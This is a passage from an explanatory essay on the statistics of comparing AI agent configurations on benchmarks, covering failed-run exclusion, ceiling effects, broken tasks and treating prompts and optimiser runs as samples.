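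Liu's proposed checks take little work. A leaderboard should show the share of runs that reached the grader next to each score. From "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", readers would have seen that only about half the runs were graded. Maintainers should also count the cost of each call once, label every recorded action with whoever took it, name the grader version behind each score, and publish the changes for each task after regrading. HAL's maintainers confirmed the three errors on their leaderboard within five weeks and added warnings, but did not change the published numbers. Liu examined only two leaderboards, so the frequency of such errors elsewhere is unknown.

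### Mixing the runs together

The best protection against outages and changes over time is to run both configurations during the same period, as in Hurlbert's interspersion. For each task, the team places one run of A next to one run of B in the job queue and randomizes their order. Each pair forms a small block of time, so anything that affects the whole block affects both configurations.

In the outage example, the 80 consecutive failures would then include about 40 runs of each configuration. Each configuration would lose about 20 passes and score 46%. If the team shuffled all 1,000 runs without pairing them, the outage might hit one configuration slightly more often, but this would typically shift the difference in scores by only 0.9 points. Interleaving doesn't recover the lost runs. A real difference of 8 points would appear as about 7.4, because 8% of the runs would fail regardless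 of configuration.

Configurations that run at the same time can also affect each other. If A and B share a limit of 20 requests per minute and A makes many more requests than B, A can use up the limit and make B fail. They can also slow each other down. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, a server produced 38.1 tokens per second for a single request, but only 31.2 for each of four simultaneous requests and 17.9 for each of eight. Under a tight time limit, the number of parallel runs could therefore change the score. Each configuration needs its own request limit, and the number of parallel runs should stay constant.

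Interleaving runs of A and B on one day shows which configuration did better under that day's conditions. Repeating the comparison on several days shows whether the advantage lasts, and each day supplies one difference between A and B. Anthropic recommends running public coding benchmarks at several times and on several days.

If the two configurations can't run together, the team can alternate whole days and treat the day as the experimental unit. With the 2-point day effects from the earlier example, running each configuration for one day adds 2.8 points to the standard error of the difference, while running each for five days adds 1.3. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* suggests the smaller precaution of repeating the comparison in the same period with the order reversed.

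### Comparing a configuration with itself

A team can estimate how much results vary between sessions by running the same configuration twice, with the two runs scheduled the way A and B would be. If A and B would run on different days, the two runs must also be on different days, because runs that share a queue can't show how much results differ between days.

The two baseline sessions in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, described in the previous section, differed by 1.17 points. Random variation between runs would typically produce a difference of about 1.4 points, so there is no sign of a session effect. But one comparison is weak evidence, because even if session effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, the two scores would be this close about 13% of the time. A useful estimate of session effects needs several repeats of the baseline on different days.

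This check would have missed the error in HAL, because two copies of Generalist would both have gone ungraded about half the time and scored similarly. Interleaving would also have missed it, because the fault depended on how the scaffold ended its conversations, not on when it ran. To find errors like this, a team has to inspect how each configuration's runs ended, starting with the share that the grader scored.

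### Which failed runs can be left out?

Even with interleaving, a team has to decide what to do with runs that crashed. Clinical researchers face the same question when patients stop taking a drug. *Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials*, a 1998 guideline from ICH, the international body that sets standards for drug trials, recommends the *intention-to-treat* principle. Under this principle, the main analysis counts every patient in their assigned group, even if they stopped treatment. Those who stop may be the ones the drug harmed or failed to help, so leaving them out could make the drug look better than it is.

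The same can happen with agents. Suppose A's prompt encourages the agent to install large packages, and 60 of its 500 runs run out of memory and crash. A passes 250 runs, while B passes 265 of 500 with no crashes. B leads by 53% to 50% if the team counts every run, but A appears to lead by 57% to 53% if the team excludes the crashes as infrastructure errors.

Anthropic's experiment shows why excluding crashed runs is misleading. If its agent scored 50% at the strictest setting with crashes counted as failures, dropping the 5.8% of runs that crashed would raise the score to 53%. But when Anthropic prevented most of those crashes by allowing more memory, the score did not clearly change, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* likewise warns that participants excluded from a trial are unlikely to be representative of the rest.

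Counting an outage as a failure measures the provider's reliability rather than the agent's performance. The FDA's *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021), an addendum to the ICH guideline, addresses a similar problem by having researchers define the question first. They may want to know how patients fare regardless of what else happens during treatment. They may count an event, such as stopping treatment because of side effects, as a failure in itself. Or they may ask what would have happened without the event, if they can justify that scenario.

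It is easy to imagine an agent running without a particular outage, and that scenario is usually relevant. A scenario in which the agent never runs out of memory is relevant only if users will have larger machines. Similarly, the addendum notes that a patient's inability to tolerate a treatment may itself be evidence of a poor outcome.

The team can therefore leave out or repeat a run if the configuration could not have caused the problem. ICH lists conditions for excluding ineligible patients without bias. The criterion must rest on information from before the random assignment, and staff must be able to apply it objectively, check all patients equally, and exclude everyone who meets it. An outage during a run happens after assignment, so it can't literally meet the first condition. The equivalent is a rule that the team writes in advance and bases on something neither configuration can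 influence, such as the provider's record of when its service was down.

| Cause of failure | Could the configuration have caused it? | Treatment in the main analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Provider outage or network loss | No | Repeat all affected runs, whatever their result |
| Request limit | Yes, by making more requests | Fix the limit and repeat both configurations, or count as a failure if users face the same limit |
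| Memory or time limit | Yes | Count as a failure |
| Crash of the agent's own software | Yes | Count as a failure |
| Grader did not run | Yes, by how it ends a run | Correct the grader and regrade both configurations |

The rule must cover successful runs too. Suppose a brief network fault affects 80 of a configuration's 500 runs without changing any results, and 40 of them pass. If the team repeats only the 40 that failed, about 20 will pass the second time, and the score will rise from 50% to 54%. *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* avoids this with a rule, adopted after its vision service failed, that treats every episode with a connection error in that service as inconclusive, regardless of the result. Repeating both runs of an interleaved pair is also safer, because a run repeated a day later no longer has the same conditions as its partner.

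*Context2Agent Bench* (2026), which tests customer-support agents, checks for causes of failure in a fixed order. It first excludes failures caused by a sandbox timeout, a grader error or a provider outage. It then counts a failure against the agent if the agent's own process crashed or timed out in the middle of a request. The two kinds of failure can look alike. In *MANGO Arena*, seven calls to DeepSeek's model still returned nothing after the developers had changed the setup, because the model had used its entire allowance of 12,000 tokens on hidden reasoning. Excluding those calls along with the network errors would have hidden a real weakness. The study recommends separately reporting the number of cases in which the agent never decided.

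Whoever classifies the failures should not know which configuration produced them. The *Lessening Organ Dysfunction With Vitamin C (LOVIT) Trial* plan let researchers exclude an ineligible patient after assignment only if two committee members agreed without knowing the patient's group. A team can remove configuration names and scores from its error logs before anyone reads them.

Choosing what to exclude after seeing the scores can invalidate even a careful test. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* simulated its rule for accepting a new agent version. Versions with no real benefit passed less than 2% of the time under ordinary conditions. When the simulated team dropped the worst tasks after seeing the results, such versions passed 32% of the time on a small set of tasks and 41% on a larger one.

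When lost runs can't be repeated, a range is less misleading than a single score. In the outage example, B's score is 42% if all 80 lost runs count as failures, 50% if the team excludes them, and 58% if all of them would have passed. ICH similarly recommends analysing both the full set of patients and those who followed the protocol, then discussing any difference. Readers can calculate such a range for agents only if they know how many runs were lost. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) examined 50 popular repositories for training and testing models and found none that reports the number of failed or skipped runs beside the score. Most drop such runs without showing a count, while others include them in the score or record them only in a log.

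## What goes wrong when almost every task is solved?

The treatment of crashed runs matters most when there are few failures. On a nearly solved benchmark, a comparison between two configurations may depend on two or three tasks. A *ceiling effect* occurs when scores are so close to the maximum that further improvement hardly changes them. A *floor effect* is the same problem when almost every score is zero.

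When agents solve almost every task, their scores usually hide real differences between them. Suppose a new prompt halves an agent's chance of failing any task. Its score rises by 20 percentage points on tasks it fails 40% of the time, but by only one point on tasks it fails 2% of the time, or one fewer failure in a sweep of 100 tasks. A team that saw both results might also wrongly conclude that the prompt helps only with hard tasks.

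Šimkovic and Träuble (2019), in *Robustness of statistical methods*, simulated how common tests behave when scores are near a ceiling or floor. Bias and uncertainty generally increased, and the tests often missed real effects. Occasionally a test gave a wrong answer, and a stronger ceiling increased the error while reducing the uncertainty around it.

Researchers can also be too quick to blame a ceiling when they find no effect. Šimkovic and Träuble describe a dispute in psychology over whether reading words about cleanliness makes people judge moral offences less harshly. When a replication found no effect, the original researcher blamed a ceiling, because many participants had given the maximum rating. Another researcher simulated the replication with its ceiling and found that it still had a 70% to 84% chance of detecting the original effect.

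### Two tasks out of a hundred

When almost every task is solved, a trivial difference can also look conclusive. Suppose a team runs configurations A and B ten times on each of 100 tasks. A passes every run, while B passes every run on 98 tasks and fails every run on the other two. Pooled across tasks, A passes 1,000 of 1,000 runs and B passes 980. Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions without a normal approximation, gives a p-value of about two in a million.

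Only two tasks, called *discordant* tasks, distinguish A from B. If A and B were equally good on tasks of this kind, each discordant task would be equally likely to favour either one, and both tasks would favour the same one half the time. The exact sign test, which counts only discordant tasks, therefore gives a p-value of 0.5.

The table shows the p-values when B always fails a given number of the 100 tasks and A always solves them all:

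| Tasks that B fails | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled test on 1,000 runs each | 0.002 | 0.000002 | < 10⁻⁸ | < 10⁻⁸ | < 10⁻⁸ | < 10⁻⁸ |
| t-test on 100 task differences | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.045 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Exact sign test | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The sign test needs at least six discordant tasks, all in the same direction, to reach significance, while the pooled test needs one. The t-test, which relies on a normal approximation, needs four, although four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight.

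For a claim about these 100 tasks alone, the pooled test gives the right answer. Ten passes against ten failures on the same task is not luck, so A really is better on the two tasks. But this doesn't show that A would do better on other tasks. Suppose that on each task, each configuration independently has a 1% chance of always failing, and otherwise always passes. A and B are then equally good on average, but the pooled test shows a significant difference in about 53% of experiments of this size.

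This follows from the earlier condition that the pooled test is too lax when (T − 1) × I > D. When A solves everything, A and B share no variation in difficulty, so D is zero. All the variation between tasks is then interaction, and the pooled test is too lax with two or more runs.

The 98 tasks that both configurations solve account for 1,960 of the 2,000 runs in the pooled test. They show that any difference between the configurations is probably small, but not which one is better. The sign test gives the same result for two discordant tasks out of 100 as for two out of three, but the estimates of how much the choice of configuration matters are very different.

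Top submissions to public leaderboards also solve and fail mostly the same tasks. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) analysed published results for 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The top two each solved 396 of the 500 tasks. Both solved 378 and neither solved 86, which leaves 36 discordant tasks, of which each submission solved 18. Among the top ten, 285 tasks were solved by all and 51 by none. An exact test on discordant tasks found no significant difference within any of the 29 neighbouring pairs in the top thirty.

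### Intervals near 0 and 100%

For a score of p, the usual confidence interval uses a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/n]. If a configuration passes everything, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. A standard error that allows for clusters is also zero, because all 100 task averages are identical.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred questions. (The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation.) They simulated evaluations with true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 100%. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time.

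The error is much larger when the true success rate is close to 100%. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of solving all 100 tasks in a test. When it does, the interval has zero width and misses the true rate. Overall, the interval contains the true rate only 63% of the time.

Three alternatives work better:

- The *Wilson interval* includes each possible true rate that is within about two standard errors of the observed score, using the standard error that this rate would produce.
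- The *exact* (Clopper-Pearson) interval replaces the normal approximation with exact binomial probabilities.
- A *Bayesian interval* starts from an assumption about which rates are plausible, here that all are equally likely, and updates it with the data.

These are the 95% intervals for all-or-nothing results on 100 tasks:

| Tasks solved | Usual | Wilson | Exact | Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
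| 100 | 100–100% | 96.3–100% | 96.4–100% | 96.4–100% |
| 98 | 95.3–100.7% | 93.0–99.4% | 93.0–99.8% | 93.0–99.4% |

For the agent with a true rate of 99%, the Wilson interval contains that rate 92% of the time and the exact interval contains it 98% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson or Bayesian interval because the exact one is usually wider than it needs to be. All three intervals also work near 0%, where the same problem arises in reverse.

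None of them corrects a wrong sample size. If the team enters A's 1,000 runs instead of its 100 tasks, the lower end of the Wilson interval rises from 96.3% to 99.6%.

### "Half as many failures"

When scores are close to 100%, developers often compare failure rates instead. Going from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, which matters to someone who runs an agent thousands of times a day.

On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the claim that A outperforms B can rest on one task. Suppose B always fails two tasks, A always fails one of those two, and both always solve the rest. A and B differ on only one task, so the sign test gives a p-value of 1. If the team runs each task 50 times and pools the runs, A fails 50 of 5,000 and B fails 100, which gives a p-value below 0.0001. The difference still comes entirely from one task, and it disappears if that task turns out to be faulty.

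Even if the three failures were on three different tasks, they would be too few to estimate the ratio of A's failure rate to B's precisely. An exact 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.01 to 9.6. The team would need about 800 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1% with the sign test, even if A never failed a task that B solved.

### Why the last failures are often broken tasks

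As agents solve more of the sound tasks, a larger share of their remaining failures comes from broken tasks, which no correct solution can pass. Suppose 5 of 100 tasks are broken. An agent that solves half of the 95 sound tasks has about 52 failures, a tenth of them from broken tasks. An agent that solves 98% of the sound tasks has about seven failures, five of them from broken tasks.

Buchanan and colleagues found 28 defective tasks in their audit of Terminal-Bench 2.0. In 16, the tests did not match the instructions, and in 12, something outside the benchmark had changed since release. Environment faults were the least common kind, and some tasks had more than one defect. Nineteen of the 28 were rated hard in the benchmark, so the defects were concentrated among the tasks on which strong agents would otherwise have differed.

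Repairing the tasks had very uneven effects. Five tasks accounted for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. These are their average pass rates across the agents tested:

| Task | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | 5% | 80% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | 5% | 69% |
| polyglot-rust-c | 5% | 67% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | 15% | 67% |
| sam-cell-seg | 0% | 53% |

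The old tests had often rejected agents' valid solutions to these tasks. On a task called overfull-hbox, the grader instead accepted wrong outputs, because a broken build had left it without a correct answer to compare against. The pass rate fell from 53% to 37% after the repair.

The order of the 19 agents stayed much the same (rank correlation 0.958), but scores changed by up to 12 points and agents moved by up to three places. The audit therefore gives good reason to doubt small differences between agents, but little reason to doubt large ones.

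OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a similar audit. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. This rate applies only to those tasks, not to the whole benchmark.

Broken tasks can also create differences between configurations. One task in OpenAI's audit required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name was not in the task description. An agent could fix the problem and still fail because it chose another name. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to the software's release notes, where it had learned of a parameter that the tests required but the description omitted. On such a task, one prompt could score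 higher than another by encouraging the agent to recall old release notes, which would not help it fix new bugs.

Some of the remaining failures are on tasks that aren't broken. Liu and colleagues point out that raters, working before these agents existed, expected 33% of the 51 tasks that none of the top ten agents solved to take more than an hour. Of the 285 tasks that all ten solved, they expected half to take under 15 minutes and none to take more than four hours. This shows that the unsolved tasks are harder, but some may still be defective, since hard tasks may also be broken more often, as they were in Terminal-Bench.

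Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from 15 older benchmarks that most people considered solved. On most of them, over half of the models' apparent failures came from wrong or ambiguous questions. But on most of the cleaned versions, no model scored 100%. Several models, for example, could not work out that when someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it got full of ink", "it" means the coffee. Discarding the last few failures as noise would have hidden these errors. A team with three discordant tasks can read all three transcripts and check for both model errors like these and the infrastructure errors described in the previous section.

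### Giving credit for more than a pass

One remedy is to record how well an agent did, where the task allows it. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) analysed published runs from eight benchmarks and found two separate problems with pass/fail scores.

First, leaderboards are too coarse to separate neighbouring agents. On three leaderboards, including SWE-bench Verified, no two neighbouring agents in the top ten differed significantly. Stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing solutions on SWE-bench Verified. This rate varied between agents by about 2 points, while neighbouring agents' scores typically differed by only 0.2 to 0.4 points. Correcting the errors reversed the order of 8 of 18 neighbouring pairs, about as many as deleting the same share of passes at random.

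The second problem is that a pass/fail score stops rising once an agent reaches the pass mark. ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests, officially uses contest scores, which separate its top ten models into three tiers. A new tier starts when a model is significantly worse than the leader of the tier above. When Dong and colleagues counted a pass for beating the median human, the top ten became a single tier, with five models passing 39 of the 40 contests. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and the pass/fail score didn't measure how far above the median they were.

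Their proposed score compares a result J, such as a running time, with a baseline and a strong reference solution:

score = log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline)

The score ranges from 0 to 3, and a solution that fails a basic validity check scores 0. Suppose the baseline program takes 100 seconds and the reference takes 50. An agent whose program takes 50 seconds scores 1, one that takes 25 seconds scores 2, and one that takes 12.5 seconds or less scores 3. Each halving of the time earns the same credit, and the unit of time doesn't affect the score. Without the upper limit, one extreme result would dominate the average when the reference barely beats the baseline.

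On ALE-Bench, this score restored the three tiers. Partial credit capped at the median human's score did not restore them, because the best models had already passed that score. On other benchmarks, the graded score helped less or not at all. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, pass/fail scores still separated the best models into four tiers, while the graded score separated them into only three.

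Dong and colleagues also reran 13 Terminal-Bench tasks that measure a quantity and then reduce it to a pass or fail. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on pass/fail. On a task about speeding up a portfolio calculation, all their runs passed, but the median speedup was 10.9 times for Claude Opus 5 and 1.3 times for the other two. Over all 13 tasks, however, the graded results separated only one of the three tied pairs (p = 0.031), and none when the comparison included only passing runs.

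Graded scores have limited use. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks measure a quantity that can be graded, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, where a bug is either fixed or not. The quantity must also matter to users, who may not care whether a fast query becomes even faster. Graded scores also don't change the unit of analysis. ALE-Bench still has 40 contests, and Dong and colleagues warn that its results reliably support only two tiers.

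### Harder tasks

The usual response to a solved benchmark is a harder one. By September 2026, the best score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 was 87.4%, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*. The 74 new tasks in version 3.0 brought the best scores down to about 34%. Scores this low leave plenty of room for improvement and make discordant tasks more likely.

Harder tasks can create the opposite problem, where weaker models solve almost none of them. GLM 5.2 scored 5.1% on version 3.0, the equivalent of about four tasks, so a developer tuning a prompt for that model would again have only a handful of tasks to compare. Dong and colleagues found the same trade-off on ALE-Bench when they raised the pass mark from the median human's score to the contest winner's. The higher mark separated the newer top ten into two tiers, but 89% of the older models scored zero on every contest. A team therefore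 needs tasks that its own configurations sometimes solve, regardless of how well the best models do.

Another option is to add more tasks of the same kind, but Liu and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a typical pair of adjacent entries in the top ten of SWE-bench Verified would take about 26,000 tasks like the existing ones.

### Removing solved tasks

Benchmark maintainers can also drop tasks that no longer distinguish agents. Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts a task as saturated when every model class in every family of the latest generation solves it in all five runs. Only two tasks met this criterion. The maintainers removed six others because of refusals, public solutions, or unresolved problems with quality or compatibility.

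Removing tasks on which the configurations don't differ saves money, but it doesn't make a comparison more informative. If the team in the central example drops the 98 tasks that both configurations always solve, A scores 100% and B scores 0%. The gap grows from 2 points to 100, but there are still only two discordant tasks, so the sign test still gives a p-value of 0.5. The same happened when Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on SWE-bench Verified using only the 209 tasks on which the top twenty differed. The gap between first and thirtieth grew from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but a test still couldn't separate any neighbouring pair.

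Terminal-Bench's rule for saturated tasks doesn't favour any of the models it covers, because all of them solve those tasks every time. Terminal-Bench also removes tasks because of refusals, which is less neutral because dropping a task that only some models refuse helps those models.

Dropping tasks based on one configuration's results can create a large bias. Suppose A and B are identical and pass each run with a probability of 90%. The team runs B five times on every task, drops the tasks that B solved all five times, and compares the configurations on the rest. About 41% of the tasks remain, and B's score on them in those five runs averages 76%, because the team kept all of B's failures and dropped many of its passes. A still averages 90%, because its results weren't used to select the tasks. Adding more tasks would make the 14-point gap look more certain. Scoring B on new runs of the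 remaining tasks would remove the gap in this example, because B's failures were random.

New runs do not help if the selected tasks are ones where B is consistently weak. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used each of 18 language models in turn to filter out easy test questions (*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*). The remaining questions were harder for all models, but especially for those built from the same base model as the filter. The ranking of models changed with the choice of filter. Human annotators also disagreed more often on the remaining questions, so filtering for difficulty had also selected for doubtful answers.

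A team can avoid this bias by choosing its tasks before the comparison, using configurations that will not take part in it. When repairing tasks, the team should inspect every discordant one without knowing which configuration passed, because inspecting only the tasks that A failed would reveal only the faults that hurt A. Solved tasks are still worth running occasionally as a separate check, because a later configuration may fail them.

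## When is a prompt or scaffold a sample of one?

A team that compares one test-first prompt with one other prompt can learn which of the two works better, but it has a sample size of one for the broader claim that test-first prompts beat other prompts. Testing them on more tasks doesn't increase that sample size, and makes it easier to draw the wrong conclusion about kinds of prompts.

Suppose the two kinds are equally good on average, but wording matters a little, so that the true scores of prompts of the same kind have a standard deviation of 2 points. The team picks one prompt of each kind, runs both once on every task and applies a paired test to the task differences. This is a valid test of whether A beats B on tasks like these. With the interaction and run-to-run variances from the earlier example, it would give a significant result this often:

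| Tasks | 50 | 500 | 5,000 | 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | 7% | 22% | 63% | 87% |

Most of these differences are real, like the one between Hurlbert's two half-fields, but it is a mistake to attribute them to the test-first instruction in general.

A test of the general claim that shuffles whole prompts between the two groups can give a p-value below 0.05 only if the team has at least four prompts of each kind. Spreading the same number of runs over more prompts also gives a more precise estimate. One prompt of each kind on 5,000 tasks gives a standard error of 2.9 points for the difference between kinds, while ten prompts of each kind on 500 tasks give about 1.1 points, provided that neither kind as a whole suits particular tasks.

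### Clark's argument about words

Psychologists faced the same problem with words. In *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973), Herbert Clark argued that the words in an experiment have their own peculiarities, just as the participants do. Before Clark's paper changed the field, according to *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013), the standard analysis treated participants as a sample from a larger population (a *random effect*) but treated the words as if they were the only ones of interest (a *fixed effect*).

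Suppose a psychologist times 50 people as they recognise 20 nouns and 20 verbs. If recognition times for words of the same type have a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds, the average times for two random sets of 20 words will typically differ by about 13 milliseconds, even if nouns and verbs are equally easy in general. Testing more people only makes the estimate of that chance difference more precise. In an agent comparison, the tasks correspond to the people and the prompts to the words.

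Clark's solution combines two tests. One, F₁, averages over words and compares participants, and the other, F₂, averages over participants and compares words. The combined statistic is

min F′ = F₁ × F₂ / (F₁ + F₂)

If F₁ and F₂ are both 6 in this experiment, each has a p-value of about 0.02, but min F′ is 3, with a p-value of about 0.09. Forster and Dickinson (1976), in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, found by simulation that F₁ or F₂ alone could give at least ten times the intended rate of false positives in extreme cases. They also found min F′ too strict when words hardly varied. Psychologists mostly settled on requiring both F₁ and F₂ to be significant. Barr and colleagues showed that this rule gives too many false positives when the effect varies a lot across both people and words.

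*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) applies the argument to language models in its re-evaluation of GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns of a related error in prompt studies. If researchers sample only one output per prompt, they can mistake random variation between outputs for an effect of the prompt.

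### Can anyone sample "prompts of this kind"?

Tal Yarkoni extended Clark's argument beyond words in *The generalizability crisis* (2020). Psychologists routinely treat participants as a sample, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly want to generalise over them. Yarkoni argued that this omission can greatly increase false positives, and that many broad claims in psychology have little to do with the statistics offered to support them.

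In *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022), Lakens and colleagues replied that nobody can define all the possible ways to put a psychological concept into practice. The same is true of prompts, since no list of all test-first prompts exists. A team can still define a smaller population and sample from it. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of political neutrality in language models, draws ten prompts for each condition from a template with 125 possible prompts. Its results generalise to those 125 prompts, but not necessarily to prompts someone else would write. The template's named features explained about 6% of the variation within a condition, while the choice of prompt as a whole explained up to 45%. Varying a few obvious features may therefore miss most of the effect of wording.

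*Observing effects in various contexts won't give us general psychological theories* (2021) raises a different objection to Yarkoni: generalisation comes from a theory of what the cases have in common, not from observing an effect in many settings. For example, a developer might think that telling an agent to write a failing test helps because the test shows the agent whether its fix works. If so, the instruction should help much less on tasks that already supply a failing test. Confirming that prediction would tell the developer more than trying another rewording of the prompt. But if the developer tested only one prompt, some accidental feature of its wording could still explain both results.

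The two approaches work well together. Lin recommends crossing the change of interest with variations that shouldn't matter, such as formatting. The team could take ten different base prompts, run each with and without the test-first instruction, and calculate the difference within each pair. Anything in a base prompt that affects both versions equally cancels out, and the ten differences show how consistently the instruction helps.

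### How much do prompts and judges add?

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, measures the uncertainty from choices like these, including the choice of language model as judge. The method builds on generalizability theory, which language testers have long used to separate the effects of raters, tasks and occasions on exam scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) applies the same theory to language models that rate text. With N test items, V prompts and M judges, the main terms are

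variance of the average = σ²_item/N + σ²_prompt/V + σ²_judge/M + …

The remaining terms cover interactions and random noise. Adding items shrinks the first term but not the next two, so with one prompt and one judge the variance can't fall below σ²_prompt + σ²_judge.

As a result, the usual confidence interval becomes less reliable as the data grow. Messing showed this with 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Three judges scored each match under five prompts, and Messing treated the average over all judges and prompts as the true value. Nominal 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt had reasonable coverage with 100 matches, but with 2,000 matches they contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra matches narrowed each interval around the average for its own judge and prompt.

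On AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular items, and 12.4% from judges reacting differently to the prompts. In this application and one on political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The correction is meant for claims that extend to other judges and prompts. If the target is a fixed panel of judges, Messing's intervals are too wide and contain the true value 99% to 100% of the time.

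Prompt wording by itself mattered much less, accounting for under 0.5% of the variance on AILuminate. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts, and all the prompt terms together made up 2.7% of the variance. Messing also tried a fifth prompt, which left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses to it were cut off before they gave an answer. Messing excluded it because it changed the answer format. Including it would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. The amount of prompt variation therefore depends heavily on which prompts count as the same kind, as Lakens and colleagues' objection would suggest. A team should write down its rule for which prompts to include before it sees the scores.

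Larger differences can appear when several choices vary together. *The Threat of Analytic Flexibility in Using Large Language Models* re-examined a study that used language models to simulate survey respondents. Across 66 alternative configurations, the correlation between the patterns in the simulated and human answers ranged from 0.23 to 0.84.

### Scaffolds and model families

Messing counts different scaffolds as prompt variants, because a scaffold sets the system prompt, the tools and the agent's loop. In data from Terminal-Bench 2.0, covering 17 models and six scaffolds, the interaction between model and scaffold had a standard deviation of 3.5 points. Two models with equal average scores across many scaffolds would therefore typically differ by about 5 points on any one scaffold. The leaderboard's published intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs of models, while Messing's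 intervals separate none, partly because Messing also treats the tasks as a sample.

Changing the scaffold can even reverse a ranking. Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, tested how well agents write software libraries for other agents to use. In the mini-SWE-agent scaffold, Anthropic's Fable 5.1 scored 47.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 45.1. In their developers' own scaffolds, Fable scored 39.9 (Claude Code) and Astra scored 44.1 (Codex). The 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either comparison, so repeating one with the same scaffolds would only have made its ranking look more certain.

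Testing a claim about scaffold design requires several scaffolds. A developer who adds a planning step to one scaffold and sees an improvement has tested only one implementation of planning. Adding the step to five existing scaffolds would give five differences to compare.

Claims about models in general need evidence from several models, and Lin warns against assuming that an effect found in one model family will hold in another. Three models from one family provide less evidence than three unrelated ones because they share much of their training. But people usually choose models deliberately and care about those particular ones, so Messing treats models as fixed. If a team supports four models, the prompt's effect on each of them is more useful than an average for a hypothetical population of models.

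### Optimisers and training runs

A prompt optimiser is a program that writes candidate prompts, tests them on practice tasks and keeps the best. The search involves chance, so a second run can end with a different prompt. If a team runs an optimiser once and tests the resulting prompt 5,000 times, it learns a great deal about that prompt, but its sample size for the optimiser is one.

*Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) ran the whole prompt search three times. The three resulting prompts raised the agent's score on new questions by between 0.079 and 0.130, with a mean of 0.107. Treating each search as one observation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.04 to 0.17. The difference between the gains on validation questions and on new ones varied much more, from 0.034 to 0.160, so someone who ran only one search could have inferred either severe overfitting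 or almost none.

With other optimisers, the variation between repeated searches ranges from negligible to large. *DLPO* (2025) reports variation of up to 20.8% across three searches on a set of school mathematics problems, while *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* (2026) found less than 2% in most settings. In *OpenJarvis* (2026), which searches over whole agent designs, repeated searches had standard deviations of 0 to 2.3 points, but the improvements were 13 to 32 points. Even one search would have been fairly convincing with improvements that large, but establishing this required repeating some of the searches.

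Some studies repeat only part of the comparison. *ESPO* (2026) ran three searches with each optimiser but only one with each variant of its own method, so its evidence about individual components is weaker. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) ran its optimiser three times on the descriptions of a commercial agent's skills but evaluated the human-written descriptions only once. Evaluating the human-written descriptions again would show how much their score varies, but a claim that the optimiser beats human writers would need descriptions by several people.

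Training a model also involves chance, and each training run starts from a random number called a seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model three times with a reward for accuracy and three times with a reward for faithful reasoning. It then measured how much the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy reward | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| Faithfulness reward | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

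Each of the six results was statistically significant within its own run. The faithfulness reward would have looked far better than the accuracy reward if only seed 2 had been run, and worse if only seed 3 had been run. A t-test that counts each training run once gives a p-value of about 0.36.

### A benchmark that repeats the design phase

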